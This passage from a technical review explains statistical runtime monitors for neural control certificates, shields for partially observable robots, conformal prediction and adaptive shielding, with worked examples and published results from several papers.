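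The proof allows any rule for choosing the stake, provided that the monitor sets the stake before it receives the next score. The proof doesn't require independent steps, and the 5 per cent limit on false alarms covers the whole run, however long it lasts. If the certificate is valid for 10,000 steps and then fails, the chance of an alarm before the failure is still at most 5 per cent. The proof doesn't limit the chance of an alarm after a violation, even a brief one that ended long ago.

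In a fleet of 1,000 robots, a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm per run could mean 50 false alarms when each robot runs once. Lowering δ to 0.1 per cent could reduce that to one, but it raises the threshold to 1,000 and increases the typical time to an alarm at a slip probability of 1/2 from 32 steps to 75.

The monitor needs a limit on how far the certificate can fall in one step, but it doesn't need the probabilities of the new environment. The length of the robot's steps determines this limit. If the robot could slide forward by 0.05 on ice, the score would be −2.25 and the proof would fail.

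An engineer who doesn't trust the step length can rely instead on the distance never going below zero. The paper's general formula then divides the change by the current distance and leaves out the required fall. This version is always safe, but its expected score is positive only if the robot slips more than half the time, so it can't detect any of the three slopes. If the robot stayed near position 5 and slipped three times in four, a monitor with a stake of 0.5 would typically need about 6,000 steps, compared with 15 using the tighter limit based on step length.

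### How much to stake

The best stake depends on how strong the violation is, which the monitor doesn't know. The table gives the typical number of steps until wealth reaches 20:

| Slip probability | Stake 1/3 | Stake 1/2 | Stake 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 (level ground) | Wealth shrinks | Wealth shrinks | Wealth shrinks |
| 5/16 (peak of the mildest slope) | 302 | 388 | Wealth shrinks |
| 1/2 (peak of the steepest slope) | 44 | 32 | 22 |

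A stake of 1 is best for the steep slope but usually misses the mild one, because the losses from forward steps there outweigh the gains from slips.

Giacobbe and colleagues therefore calculate the stake from past scores. Their log-return strategy uses the stake that would have earned the most so far, up to a cap. After 40 slips in 100 steps, that stake would be 0.8. A more cautious strategy divides the sum of the scores by twice the sum of their squares, which gives 0.29 for the same 100 steps. Both strategies set the stake to zero when the past scores add up to zero or less.

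Past scores aren't equally relevant, and the team compared three ways of weighting them. Uniform weighting gives all stored scores equal weight. Temporal weighting gives more weight to recent scores, which helps when the environment has just changed. Spatial weighting gives more weight to scores from states near the current one, which helps when the problem is confined to one place, such as a slope or a wet patch that the robot crosses repeatedly.

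The monitor also keeps part of its wealth in reserve and opens a new account every 256 observations, so that losses from a long uneventful period don't delay a later alarm. But each account starts with only part of the wealth, so it can take longer to raise an alarm. In the tests with control systems and neural networks, the first account received half the wealth and the next a sixth. An account that starts with a sixth has to grow 120-fold to reach 20 without help from the others, which takes about 52 steps instead of 32 at a slip probability of 1/2.

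### What the monitors detected

The team tested the monitors on artificial processes, on three control systems with known physics, and on neural controllers. All monitors in the table used the threshold of 20, and the percentages are averages over many settings, with 50 runs per setting.

| Tests | Settings | Uniform | Temporal | Spatial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial processes | 18 | 62.2% | 77.0% | 79.6% |
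| Control systems | 18 | 29.7% | 28.2% | 83.8% |
| Neural controllers, certificate must not rise | 48 | 10.7% | 10.8% | 43.1% |
| Neural controllers, certificate must fall slightly | 48 | 71.9% | 71.7% | 77.8% |
| Neural controllers, certificate must fall twice as fast | 48 | 76.1% | 76.3% | 81.0% |

A building's heating system shows why location matters. The condition on this system's certificate allows the certificate to rise slightly per step on average. When the heating lost 8 per cent of its power, the condition failed at about a quarter of the observations, but the certificate's average change over the whole run stayed within the allowed rise. The uniform and temporal monitors raised no alarm in 50 runs, while the spatial monitor raised one in every run, after a median of 3,043 observations. With a loss of 12 per cent, the spatial monitor's median was 732.

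Spatial weighting isn't always best. When an artificial process changed partway through a run, a temporal monitor with a suitable memory had a median delay of 575 observations, compared with 3,204 for the uniform one. For violations present from the start, uniform weighting did as well as any other. On the hill, the median delays were between about 440 and 670 observations after the robot reached the slope. These delays are much longer than 32 steps mainly because the slope begins gently. Even at normal speed, the robot needs about 400 steps to get from position 7 to the steepest point.

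The monitors often missed weak violations, even persistent ones. A standard linear controller with 5 per cent weaker feedback violated the condition at every observation, but each of the three monitors raised the alarm in at most 19 of 50 runs. With 20 per cent weaker feedback, all three detected the violation in every run.

### The neural controllers

The neural tests used 16 pairs of controllers and certificates from earlier work, including two for a pendulum. The team kept the networks fixed and added slippery terrain to a collision-avoidance task, fluctuating sensor offsets to the linear systems, random torque to the pendulum, and a constant motor error to the remaining system. They tested each pair at three strengths of change, for a total of 48 settings.

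When the monitor tested only whether the certificate rose on average, spatial weighting raised an alarm in at least half the runs in 20 of the 48 settings, and uniform weighting did so in four. The delays in those 20 settings ranged from about 600 to nearly 20,000 observations. For one of the pendulum certificates, spatial weighting needed between 3,691 and 4,807 observations to raise an alarm in half the runs, and uniform weighting needed between 11,656 and 13,353. For the other pendulum certificate, neither weighting raised an alarm in half the runs.

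The 43.1 per cent in the table isn't the share of violations that the monitor found, because nobody knows exactly how many of these runs contained a violation. Some of the runs without an alarm may have had none. The team had also slowed the systems down to get longer runs and weakened most of the controllers. Nobody has verified the certificates for these altered systems, even without the added disturbances. The higher percentages in the last two rows come from applying a stricter requirement to the same runs, so they don't show that the monitor became better at finding the same fault.

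Giacobbe and colleagues do prove one result about detection, but it has conditions. Suppose that the expected score is at least ε at every step, no score exceeds 1, and one account with initial wealth ρ bets a constant ε/2. The alarm then comes within N steps with probability at least 1 − γ if

N ≥ (8/ε²) × ln(1/(δργ))

For a robot that always slips with probability 1/2, ε is 0.25. With ρ = 1 and both error probabilities at 5 per cent, N is 767, far more than the typical 32 steps, because the bound must also cover unlucky runs. At a slip probability of 5/16, N is about 12,300, nearly seven times the length of the robot's normal journey. An engineer also has to know ε in advance to choose that stake, and in a new environment ε is unknown.

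### Testing the model instead

A monitor can also test the model behind the certificate. In *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models*, Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2026) do this by betting on the next state, for models such as interval MDPs. In their example, the model assumes that a robot on a line of cells moves in the intended direction with a probability between 0.65 and 0.85. A wind from the left raises the actual probability to 0.95 for moves to the right and lowers it to 0.55 for moves to the left. If the robot always tries to move right, and each bet multiplies the monitor's wealth by 1.1 after a move to the right and by 0.4 after a slip, the wealth grows from 1 to 20 in about 67 steps.

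They prove that, for a broad class of such models, every monitor with a limited false-alarm probability can be matched by a betting monitor that has the same limit and never raises the alarm later. However, the speed of detection depends heavily on what the monitor bets on. With a robot that mostly tried to go left, a monitor that estimated the probabilities separately for each cell took about 2,100 steps to raise the alarm. One that used the robot's position to pool evidence from all the cells took about 350, and an ideal monitor that was given the wind in advance took 130. Across 835 test cases, their general-purpose monitor missed 5.0 per cent of the runs in which such an ideal monitor raised an alarm, and the cell-by-cell monitor missed 21.5 per cent.

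The two kinds of monitor react to different changes. The platform robot's 95 per cent guarantee still holds if the chance of falling from near the edge rises from 1 to 4.5 per cent. If the chance rises to only 2 per cent, a monitor that tests for exactly 1 per cent should eventually raise an alarm, even though the guarantee still holds. A certificate monitor would not raise an alarm, which avoids unnecessary stops but gives the engineer less warning that the platform is getting slippery.

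### Whether the alarm comes in time

The monitor has plenty of time to raise an alarm for the hill robot, because the robot slips often and a single slip does no damage. On the platform, the evidence may arrive too late. The certificate there was 1 in the centre, 2 near the edge and 20 after a fall. Suppose rain raises the chance of falling from near the edge to 10 per cent. The expected next value is then 2.94, which is above the current value of 2, so the certificate is invalid. But until the robot falls, nearly every visit to the edge ends with a return to the centre. Each return lowers the monitor's wealth, so the monitor has no strong evidence of the problem until the first fall.

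The published delays run from the start of the disturbance to the alarm, so they don't show how much time was left to prevent a failure. Giacobbe and colleagues leave the response to an alarm, such as blocking dangerous actions or repairing the controller, to future work.

Other monitors look ahead. One of Yu and colleagues' two monitors estimates the time remaining before a violation and warns when it gets too short. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) describes another approach, in which the monitor re-verifies the certificate during operation over a limited future period.

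Mitsch and Platzer (2018), in *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*, use limits instead of probabilities, so a single measurement outside the limits triggers an alarm. They point out that a car's monitor has to check the stopping distance, which depends on speed, because an alarm comes too late if the car is already too close to another one. They also prove that a backup controller can keep the system safe after an alarm. This is practical for a wrong command, because the backup can replace the command before the motors carry it out. When the physical behavior is unexpected, however, the proof requires the backup to act from the moment the deviation begins, and a sensor can register the deviation only afterwards.

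### When the monitor's own sensor is wrong

The betting test calculates the certificate from the true state. A constant error in the hill robot's position does no harm because it cancels when the monitor subtracts one reading from the next. A drifting sensor is much worse. If the measured distance drifts downwards by 0.005 per step, a robot that slips half the time seems to be making normal progress. Its expected score is zero, so the monitor can't detect the violation. If the reading drifts upwards at the same rate, a robot on level ground scores 1 for a slip and 0 for a forward step. With a stake of 0.5, its monitor typically raises a false alarm after about 30 steps.

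Random sensor errors can break the false-alarm guarantee even if they average to zero. After a reading that happens to be too low, the next one will probably be higher, so the measured certificate tends to rise even when the robot is behaving correctly. A strategy that bets after low readings could therefore gain enough wealth from sensor noise alone to raise a false alarm.

If the sensor error has a known limit e, the engineer can restore the guarantee by subtracting 2e from every measured change and enlarging the scale to match. For the hill robot, correcting for an error of up to 0.005, half the length of a step, would keep the monitor from detecting any slip probability up to 3/4. Comparing readings ten steps apart would help, because the effect of the slips adds up over those steps and the sensor error doesn't, but the monitor would then have fewer scores to bet on.

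A monitor that receives only camera images must also estimate distances and speeds from pixels, and *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (2026) requires the guarantee to account for the uncertainty in those estimates. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (2026) calls a monitor cautious if it never reports a lower risk than an ideal monitor with the same sensor readings would. Even the ideal monitor can be wrong, because the readings may not reveal the danger. Deliberate interference is even harder to handle because, according to *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026), the known guarantees for systems that switch to a backup controller assume that the monitor's estimation error is either zero or random.

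In some of the heating tests, the controller read a temperature 1 to 3 degrees too low, while the monitor received the true temperature. In a real building, both might well use the same thermometer. The monitor would then calculate the certificate from the same wrong temperature, and it could miss the fault unless it had a second thermometer.

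## Agents that see only part of their state

A controller with an unreliable sensor can compare each reading with earlier ones, so its best action may depend on the whole history of observations. Carr, Junges and colleagues studied this problem in six small simulated grid worlds in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022). In one of them, a robot has to get through a maze of traps without knowing exactly where it started or how far each move takes it. The researchers trained the robots with a shield, a component that blocks actions it classifies as unsafe, and no shielded robot broke the safety rule. The shield needs a correct list of all possible events, but not their probabilities.

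### Updating a belief

Suppose a robot wants to cross a passage that contains a hazard with probability 0.1. Its sensor reports "alarm" or "clear" and is right 90 per cent of the time. Out of 1,000 such passages, 100 contain a hazard, and the sensor wrongly reports "clear" in 10 of those. It correctly reports "clear" in 810 of the 900 safe passages. After a "clear" reading, the probability of a hazard is therefore

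10 / (10 + 810) = 0.012

The sensor reports an alarm in 90 passages with a hazard and in 90 without one, so an alarm raises the probability to 0.5.

Now suppose a safe crossing earns 10 points, hitting the hazard loses 100, and waiting earns nothing. Crossing is then worthwhile if the probability of a hazard is below 1 in 11.

| Readings so far | Probability of a hazard | Expected points for crossing | Better action |
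|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | −1 | Wait |
| Clear | 1.2% | 8.7 | Cross |
| Alarm | 50% | −45 | Wait |
| Alarm, clear | 10% | −1 | Wait |
| Alarm, clear, clear | 1.2% | 8.7 | Cross |

The robot should cross after reading "clear", but wait after reading "alarm" and then "clear". A controller that receives only the latest reading can't do both, because that reading is "clear" in both cases.

The table assumes that the sensor's errors are independent and that the hazard stays where it is. If the state can change, the controller first predicts the change and then corrects the prediction with the new reading z:

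new belief in s′ = (probability of z in s′) × (sum over s of belief in s × P(s, a, s′)) / (probability of z)

Here P(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a takes the system from s to s′. Suppose the hazard is another robot, which enters an empty passage with probability 0.05 per step and leaves an occupied one with probability 0.2. One step after a "clear" reading, the probability of a hazard has risen from 0.012 to

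0.012 × 0.8 + 0.988 × 0.05 = 0.059

and a second "clear" lowers it to about 0.007.

### Why beliefs make verification hard

With two states, a belief is a single number between 0 and 1. The maze of traps has 37 states, so a belief about it consists of 36 independent numbers. An analyst can treat beliefs as the states of a new MDP, but this MDP generally has infinitely many states even when the original has a few. With the moving hazard, the order of the readings matters, so 20 readings can lead to more than a million different beliefs.

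The controller also needs memory. In an ordinary MDP, the present state is enough to choose the best action. *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs* (Junges, Jansen and Seshia, 2020) reports that with partial observation, the controller may need memory that grows exponentially with the number of states, even for the simple task of reaching a target with probability 1 while avoiding unsafe states.

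When the task has no time limit, some questions about POMDPs are undecidable, meaning that no program can answer them correctly for every POMDP in finite time. Madani, Hanks and Condon (2003), in *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems*, proved this for the question of whether any controller can succeed with more than a given probability.

The difficulty arises even for a robot with no sensors, which can only carry out a fixed list of commands. A program that tries longer and longer lists will eventually find one that is good enough, if one exists. Otherwise, the program can never safely stop, because it can't rule out that a longer list would succeed.

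Approximate answers don't avoid the problem. *What is Decidable about Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes with ω-Regular Objectives* (Chatterjee, Chmelik and Tracol, 2013) describes a version where it is given that either some list succeeds with a probability of at least, say, 99 per cent, or every list succeeds with a probability of at most 1 per cent. Even then, no program can always determine which is true.

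These results are about finding a controller, and checking a given one can be much easier. If the controller's memory has finitely many possible contents, each combination of state and memory becomes one state of a Markov chain. For the maze and a controller with ten possible memory contents, the chain has 370 states, and a program can calculate the failure probability for runs of any length. Neural networks with memory are harder to check because they usually store real numbers, which have too many possible values to list.

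### Questions that remain decidable

If the analyst limits the number of steps, there are only finitely many possible histories, so a program can find the best controller, though often very slowly. Discounting has a similar effect. With a discount of 0.95 and at most one point per step, the rewards after the first 149 steps together add less than 0.01 points to the return, so a program can ignore them and still come close to the best return.

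Limiting the controller's memory also helps. *On the Computational Complexity of Stochastic Controller Optimization in POMDPs* (Vlassis, Littman and Barber, 2012) considers "blind" controllers, which choose actions with fixed probabilities whatever happens. Finding the best one is decidable but NP-hard, so no known method is fast for every large problem.

Questions about probabilities of exactly 0 or 1 are often decidable too. A program can determine whether some controller reaches the target with probability 1 and enters an unsafe state with probability 0. The computing time grows exponentially with the number of states in the worst case, but *A Symbolic SAT-based Algorithm for Almost-sure Reachability with Small Strategies in POMDPs* (2015) notes that controllers with little memory may be enough in practice, and searches for those. Whether controllers can reach the target with probability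 arbitrarily close to 1 is undecidable in general, but *Limit-sure reachability for small memory policies in POMDPs is NP-complete* (2024) shows that the question becomes decidable for controllers with little memory.

For tasks that never end, such as returning to a charging station again and again, Chatterjee and colleagues prove that a program can decide whether some controller with finite memory succeeds with probability 1. For other thresholds, such as 0.99, the question is undecidable even with finite memory.

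*Revelations* (Belly, Fijalkow and colleagues, 2024) studies systems that regularly reveal their exact state, for instance because they sometimes restart and give a signal when they do. In such systems, a program can answer many questions about endless tasks by tracking which states are possible and ignoring their probabilities. Without these revelations, that method can fail. Suppose a system leaves state A for good with probability one half at each step, and the controller receives no readings. After 20 steps, the probability that the system is still in A is about one in a million, but A always stays on the list of possible states.

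ACAS X, the US Federal Aviation Administration's family of collision-avoidance systems for aircraft, uses an approximation to choose its advice. Before any flight, a program calculates the value of each piece of advice, such as "climb" or "descend", in each state of the two aircraft, as if the system would always know the state exactly. In flight, the system estimates the probability of each state from noisy measurements, averages the stored values weighted by these probabilities, and gives the advice with the highest average. This accounts for present uncertainty, but it assumes in effect that all uncertainty will disappear after the next step, so an action gets no credit for making later decisions better informed. A robot that used this rule at the passage would never give up any reward for an extra sensor reading, because the rule assumes that the robot will soon know its state anyway.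 The approximation probably does less harm in ACAS X, because new measurements arrive whatever advice the system gives.

### How a shield works

Suppose first that the shield receives the true state. It has to block more than the actions that cause immediate failure, because by then a robot may be moving too fast to stop before the edge. A program therefore starts with the set of all safe states and removes each one where every action might lead outside the set. It repeats this until nothing changes. Every remaining state has at least one action that is certain to keep the robot inside the set, and the shield allows only such actions.

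In *Automata Learning meets Shielding*, Tappler and colleagues (2022) credit Alshiekh and colleagues with proposing shields for reinforcement learning. Later researchers computed shields that look a limited number of steps ahead in an MDP and applied them to 31 Atari games.

A shield can also replace a dangerous action with a safe one. *Scalable Synthesis of Verified Controllers in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xiong and Jagannathan, 2021) uses a neural network to keep a pendulum swinging, with simple linear controllers as a backup. Earlier methods built the backup by imitating the network. When the network's reward covered only safety, a verification tool proved 35 of 50 such imitations safe, but when the reward also encouraged movement, it proved none safe. Xiong and Jagannathan therefore design the backup from the physics and the safety requirement alone, which allowed them to verify systems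 with more than 800 variables. The proof covers a fixed number of steps (200 for the pendulum), and the shield requires the true state as input.

### Tracking which states are possible

Carr and colleagues' shield doesn't receive the true state, so it keeps a list of the states the robot could be in, called the belief support. It allows an action only if the action is safe from every state on the list.

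Suppose the platform robot starts five cells from the drop, and each forward command moves it one or two cells. After one command, it is four or three cells from the drop. After two, it is three, two or one cells away. A third command could take it over the edge, so the shield blocks that command. If a sensor reliably reports that the robot is more than two cells from the drop, it must be three cells away, and the shield allows another move.

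The exact probabilities don't matter for this kind of safety. If an action might cause a failure from even one state on the list, and that state has a probability above zero, the total failure probability is above zero. The belief MDP, which has infinitely many states, therefore reduces to a finite MDP whose states are lists.

A world with 37 states can still have up to 137 billion lists, so Junges and colleagues avoid checking them one by one. They start from the target and use a SAT solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of logical conditions, to find simple controllers that lead there safely from other lists. They then treat those lists as solved and continue the search from them. The method has worked for models with billions of lists, but it may miss some safe ones, and the shield then blocks actions it could have allowed.

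A shield that only avoids danger can leave the robot with no permitted action or let it enter a dead end. Carr and colleagues therefore also require that the target stay reachable. The shield can't make the robot go to the target, but they prove that a robot that keeps trying every permitted action will eventually reach it. The proof gives no limit on how long this takes.

### Results in six grid worlds

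The six worlds have between 37 and 5,976 states.

| World | States | Task | Time to compute the shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle | 37 | Get through a maze of traps | 2 s |
| Refuel | 270 | Cross the grid without running out of energy | 6 s |
| Rocks | 331 | Find a valuable rock and deliver it | 19 s |
| Evade | 4,232 | Reach a door and escape a faster robot | 142 s |
| Intercept | 4,705 | Catch a robot before it leaves | 116 s |
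| Avoid | 5,976 | Get past patrolling robots | 167 s |

Carr and colleagues tested five standard learning algorithms and report safety violations for one of them, REINFORCE. The figures are averages over the six worlds for 5,000 episodes, each of which can have at most one violation.

| Training | Violations during training | Violations afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield always on | 0 | 0 |
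| Shield switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield phased out | 27 | 5 |

The team phased out the shield by applying it at random, less and less often, so that the robot occasionally received the penalty for a dangerous action. Few violations remained, which suggests that the controller had learned most of what the shield enforced, but its safety was no longer guaranteed.

The two zeros follow from the theory, because the team computed the shields from the same models they used as simulators. The zeros show that the software worked, but not what happens when a model is wrong.

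The shield also sped up learning in several worlds. In the maze, a robot that chose its actions at random crashed after about 12 steps without the shield. With the shield, it couldn't crash and reached the exit after about 47 steps, so the learning program received examples of success from the start. An unshielded robot in the maze that received the lists of possible states and permitted actions still did worse than a shielded robot that received only the ordinary observations.

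The maze also shows how an unshielded controller accepts risk. At one point it estimated the value of going south at 784 points and of going west at 733. South was better from some of the positions it might have been in but risked a collision from another. The controller went south, then south again at the next step, and hit a trap.

In Evade, the shield helped much less. It raised the success rate of random actions from about 1 per cent to 8 per cent, and the trained controller improved only slightly. The collisions that the shield prevented were very unlikely, so an unshielded robot that risked them rarely collided.

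### The cost of ignoring probabilities

The shield treats every possible failure alike, however unlikely. For example, it blocks the platform robot's third forward command whether the robot is as likely to move two cells as one or moves two cells only once in a thousand commands. Three forward commands would take the robot over the edge half the time in the first case and about three times in a million in the second.

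A risk of three in a million might be acceptable for a single delivery, but over a million deliveries it gives a 95 per cent chance of at least one fall. The shield's guarantee covers unlimited time. The shield can also reduce performance. In Refuel, it made the rover turn back to recharge whenever it might otherwise run out of energy. In very short episodes, an unshielded rover did better because it took that risk and often succeeded.

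Ignoring probabilities is a bigger problem when the sensor is noisy. The sensor at the passage is right 90 per cent of the time, so a "clear" reading never rules out a hazard. After ten independent "clear" readings, the probability of a hazard is about 1 in 31 billion, but the hazard is still on the list, so the shield blocks the crossing. The shield can use a reading only if some states could never produce it. Sensors with strict error limits meet this condition, but a camera network like TaxiNet probably doesn't.

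### What the model must contain

The shield stays valid when probabilities change. If wear makes a wheel slip in 40 per cent of moves instead of 1 per cent, the guarantee still holds, as long as the model already included slipping. Most of the earlier proofs would need new calculations after such a change.

But the model has to include everything that can happen. Suppose the platform robot can slide three cells on a wet floor, but the model allows only one or two. After a slide, the robot's true position may not be on the list of possible positions, and the shield may then allow a fatal move. The same can happen if a broken sensor gives a reading that the model doesn't allow in the robot's true state.

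If the only aim is to avoid unsafe states, the model can safely include transitions that never occur. For example, a model that includes slides of three cells still protects a robot that never slides, although it makes the shield stricter. If the robot also has to reach a target, Carr and colleagues require the model to contain exactly the transitions that can occur, because otherwise the only route to the target in the model might depend on a transition that is impossible in reality.

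*Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding* (2023) uses the same kind of shield for programs that plan during operation. This shield also requires a failure probability of exactly zero. No action meets this requirement if a gust of wind could push an aircraft off the taxiway from every position, however rarely.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction also produces a list of possible states but leaves out the unlikely ones. Suppose a tester has measured the error of a distance sensor 99 times and wants a bound that the next error exceeds with at most 5 per cent probability. The bound is the 95th smallest of the 99 errors.

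To see why, put the new error together with the old ones. If the errors are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 100 is equally likely, the new one is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It exceeds the 95th smallest old error only if it is among the five largest of the 100, which has a probability of 5 per cent. In general, for n old errors and an allowance of α, the rank of the bound is

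k = (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up

The errors can have any distribution, and the tester doesn't need to know it. With a 5 per cent allowance and fewer than 19 errors, k is greater than n, so the method gives no bound.

For a network that classifies pictures, a common measure of error is one minus the probability the network gives the true class. If the bound on this error is 0.9, the list contains every class with a probability of at least 0.1. For example, if the network gives a picture a 70 per cent probability of being "centre", 25 per cent "right" and 5 per cent "left", the list is "centre" and "right".

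The 95 per cent is an average over all pictures. If one picture in ten is dark, and the list contains the true class for 99 per cent of bright pictures but only 59 per cent of dark ones, the average is still 95 per cent.

### A conformal shield for taxiing

*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* uses these lists to avoid modeling the camera. A program first computes a shield for an aircraft that knows its exact position. For each state and action, it calculates the probability of failure over the next five steps, assuming later steering keeps that probability as low as possible. The shield allows the action if the probability is below a limit. During operation, the conformal shield allows an action only if the first shield allows it in every state on the list.

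Suppose all three commands are acceptable when the aircraft is centred and heading straight, but only a left turn is acceptable when it is right of centre and heading right. If both states are on the list, the shield allows only a left turn. If the list also includes a state that requires a right turn, no command is acceptable in every state on the list, so the aircraft has no allowed command.

With perfect sensing, and if the aircraft never gets stuck, the team proves that the failure probability over n steps is at most

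1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ

where λ is the limit for a single action. The experiments used limits of 10, 20 and 30 per cent. Even with the strictest, the bound is 96 per cent after 30 steps. To get it below 1 per cent, λ would have to be about 0.03 per cent, and the aircraft would probably get stuck far more often. The theorem doesn't apply to an aircraft that relies on a camera.

The experiments used a small wheeled robot in a simulator instead of the aircraft. The team collected 5,500 pictures and used 825 of them (15 per cent) to calibrate the lists. They compared the conformal shield with one that used only the network's single best estimate, over runs of up to 30 steps.

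The conformal shield generally lowered the probability of leaving the taxiway or turning too far. With lists meant to contain the true state 95 per cent of the time, the robot seldom got stuck and completed more runs than with the ordinary shield. With 99 or 99.5 per cent, the lists grew longer and the robot very often got stuck, so it completed fewer runs. Some of the reduction in failures there came from runs that ended early because it got stuck. Getting stuck may be safe if the aircraft then stops and calls a pilot, but the study doesn't model this.

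The team calculated these results from a table of the network's errors on test pictures. As with the TaxiNet table, the results don't cover errors that persist from one picture to the next.

### Exchangeability in a closed loop

The 95 per cent guarantee holds only if the pictures taken during operation are exchangeable with the calibration pictures. The team calibrated with the robot placed at random on the taxiway, but during operation the robot's position depends on its earlier commands, which depend on the shield and therefore on the calibration.

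Suppose the lists contain the true state for 97 per cent of pictures near the centreline but only 77 per cent of those near the edge. If one calibration picture in ten comes from near the edge, the average is

0.9 × 0.97 + 0.1 × 0.77 = 0.95

If a crosswind then keeps the robot near the edge for 40 per cent of its run, its lists contain the true state only 89 per cent of the time on average, and so miss it at more than twice the calibrated rate. A robot that steers well would stay near the centre and have a better average, but its lists would still be least reliable near the edge, where a wrong command does the most harm.

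The team recognises this problem. They want to guarantee that each permitted action is acceptable with at least the chosen probability, but they can't yet. They suggest running the shielded robot, recalibrating with the pictures from those runs, and repeating. They haven't investigated whether this would establish the guarantee, and each recalibration changes the shield and therefore the robot's path.

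The guarantee also covers only one picture at a time. To cover a whole run, the tester would have to divide the permitted error among the pictures, as with the bins for the braking system. For a run of 30 pictures, a total permitted error of 5 per cent leaves 0.17 per cent for each picture. This would require at least 599 calibration pictures and lead to much longer lists.

A tester could instead calibrate with whole runs, by recording 99 independent runs, noting the largest error in each, and using the 95th smallest of these errors as the bound. In a new run under the same conditions, every error would stay within the bound with a probability of at least 95 per cent, even if a shadow affected all the pictures. But the controller would have to be the same as in the recorded runs. If the shield started using the new bound, it would change the robot's commands and therefore the pictures, so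 the 99 runs would no longer be a fair sample.

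## Robots whose friction or gravity changes

Carr and colleagues' shield works only if the analyst has listed every possible event in advance. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues, 2025) instead estimates a robot's physics while it moves, and its shield uses the latest estimate to predict where each action would lead. Kwon and colleagues tested it on simulated robots whose friction, mass and gravity differed from run to run, and the robots had no sensors to measure these. Their theory gives an upper limit on how often a robot breaks the safety rule on average, but not on the probability that it breaks the rule at least once.

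### Parameters that stay, drift or jump

A person who picks up an unfamiliar bat doesn't know its exact weight, but learns a lot from a swing or two. Doshi-Velez and Konidaris (2013), in *Hidden Parameter Markov Decision Processes*, use this example to introduce a model for families of similar tasks. A hidden-parameter MDP draws a parameter θ at random at the start of each episode, and then

next state = f(state, action, θ, disturbance)

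with the same θ at every step. The controller receives the state but not θ. The model is therefore a POMDP, but an easy one, because the hidden part never changes during an episode and every step adds evidence about the same number. Doshi-Velez and Konidaris also assume that the controller knows when a new episode begins.

A parcel's weight stays fixed for a whole trip, so old measurements of it remain valid. Tyre grip drifts as the tyres wear, so old measurements slowly become less useful. When a robot drives from dry concrete onto ice, its grip drops abruptly, and its earlier grip measurements become misleading.

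Kwon and colleagues' theory and experiments cover only parameters that stay fixed within an episode. The "shifts" in their title happen between episodes, when the robot restarts from a new position. *Ada-Diffuser* (2026) describes another version of the model, in which θ evolves from one episode to the next. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) gives θ its own transition probabilities, so that it can change during an episode.

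### Estimating the physics from recent steps

Suppose a robot's speed follows the rule

change in speed = b₁ × push − b₂ × speed

where b₁ depends on the robot's mass and b₂ on friction. From rest, a push of 1 raises the speed by 0.5, so b₁ is 0.5. At a speed of 2, the same push raises it by only 0.1, so b₂ is 0.2. After these two steps, the program can predict the effect of any push at any speed. With more data, it chooses the coefficients that give the smallest total squared error.

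Kwon and colleagues' function encoder works the same way, except that its building blocks are neural networks instead of "push" and "speed". They trained these networks beforehand on 1,000 simulated episodes of 1,000 steps each, with different physics in each episode. During operation, the networks stay fixed and the program recalculates only the few coefficients that combine them. Doshi-Velez and Konidaris had earlier used Gaussian processes as building blocks, but Killian and Konidaris (2017) report in *Robust and Efficient Transfer Learning with Hidden Parameter Markov Decision Processes* that these scaled poorly.

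Data from similar machines can make a model's predictions for a new machine much more accurate. In a cart-pole test, Doshi-Velez and Konidaris gave their model data from several poles and then 50 steps with a pole of a different mass or length. The model's mean squared error in predicting changes in the pole's angular velocity was about a fifteenth that of a model trained on the 50 steps alone.

The policy receives the coefficients along with the state. Training resembles domain randomization, except that the coefficients give the policy an estimate of its current environment, which Swift's network lacked.

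### A penalty in training and a shield in operation

During training, Kwon and colleagues add a safety term to the expected return of each action. In simplified form,

safety term = − (probability of similar actions × their expected future cost) / (expected future cost over all actions)

The robot incurs a cost of 1 whenever it breaks the safety rule, for example by coming too close to an obstacle. Suppose the policy cuts close to an obstacle 30 per cent of the time, with an expected future cost of 10, and otherwise takes a wide route with an expected future cost of 1. Weighted by probability, the two routes contribute 3 and 0.7 to a total of 3.7. The safety term for each route is its share of that total, made negative, which gives −0.81 for the close route and −0.19 for the wide one. Because the term always lies between −1 and 0, it is easier to balance against the reward than the raw cost,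 which varies greatly between tasks.

The formula can give the safer route the larger penalty. If the policy takes the close route only 1 per cent of the time, the terms become −0.09 for that route and −0.91 for the wide, safer one. Kwon and colleagues want to encourage actions that the policy has rarely tried, but an action may be rare because it is dangerous.

In operation, the shield lets the policy act freely while the robot is too far from any obstacle to hit it in one step. Closer in, it draws several candidate actions from the policy, predicts the next state for each, and calculates

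score = predicted distance − required distance − 2 × error margin

The margin counts twice because the predicted positions of the robot and the obstacle could both be wrong. With a required distance of 20 centimetres and a margin of 3, a predicted distance of 24 gives a score of −2, so the shield blocks the action. A predicted distance of 27 gives a score of +1, so the action is acceptable. The shield picks at random among the acceptable actions with the best scores. If no candidate is acceptable, it takes the one with the highest score.

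Conformal prediction sets the margin so that about 2 per cent of prediction errors exceed it. In the first 100 steps of each episode, the program collects errors without applying the margin. Standard conformal prediction assumes exchangeable data, but successive steps of one run aren't exchangeable, so the team uses an adaptive version that adjusts the margin as new errors arrive to keep the share near 2 per cent.

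### Two per cent of the steps

The proof of the average-cost bound is short. Let δ be the probability that a prediction error exceeds the margin, and e the probability that no action is acceptable. If the shield finds an acceptable action, the robot breaks the rule with a probability of at most δ. If it finds none, the proof assumes that the robot breaks the rule. Therefore

expected cost per step ≤ (1 − e) × δ + e = δ + e × (1 − δ)

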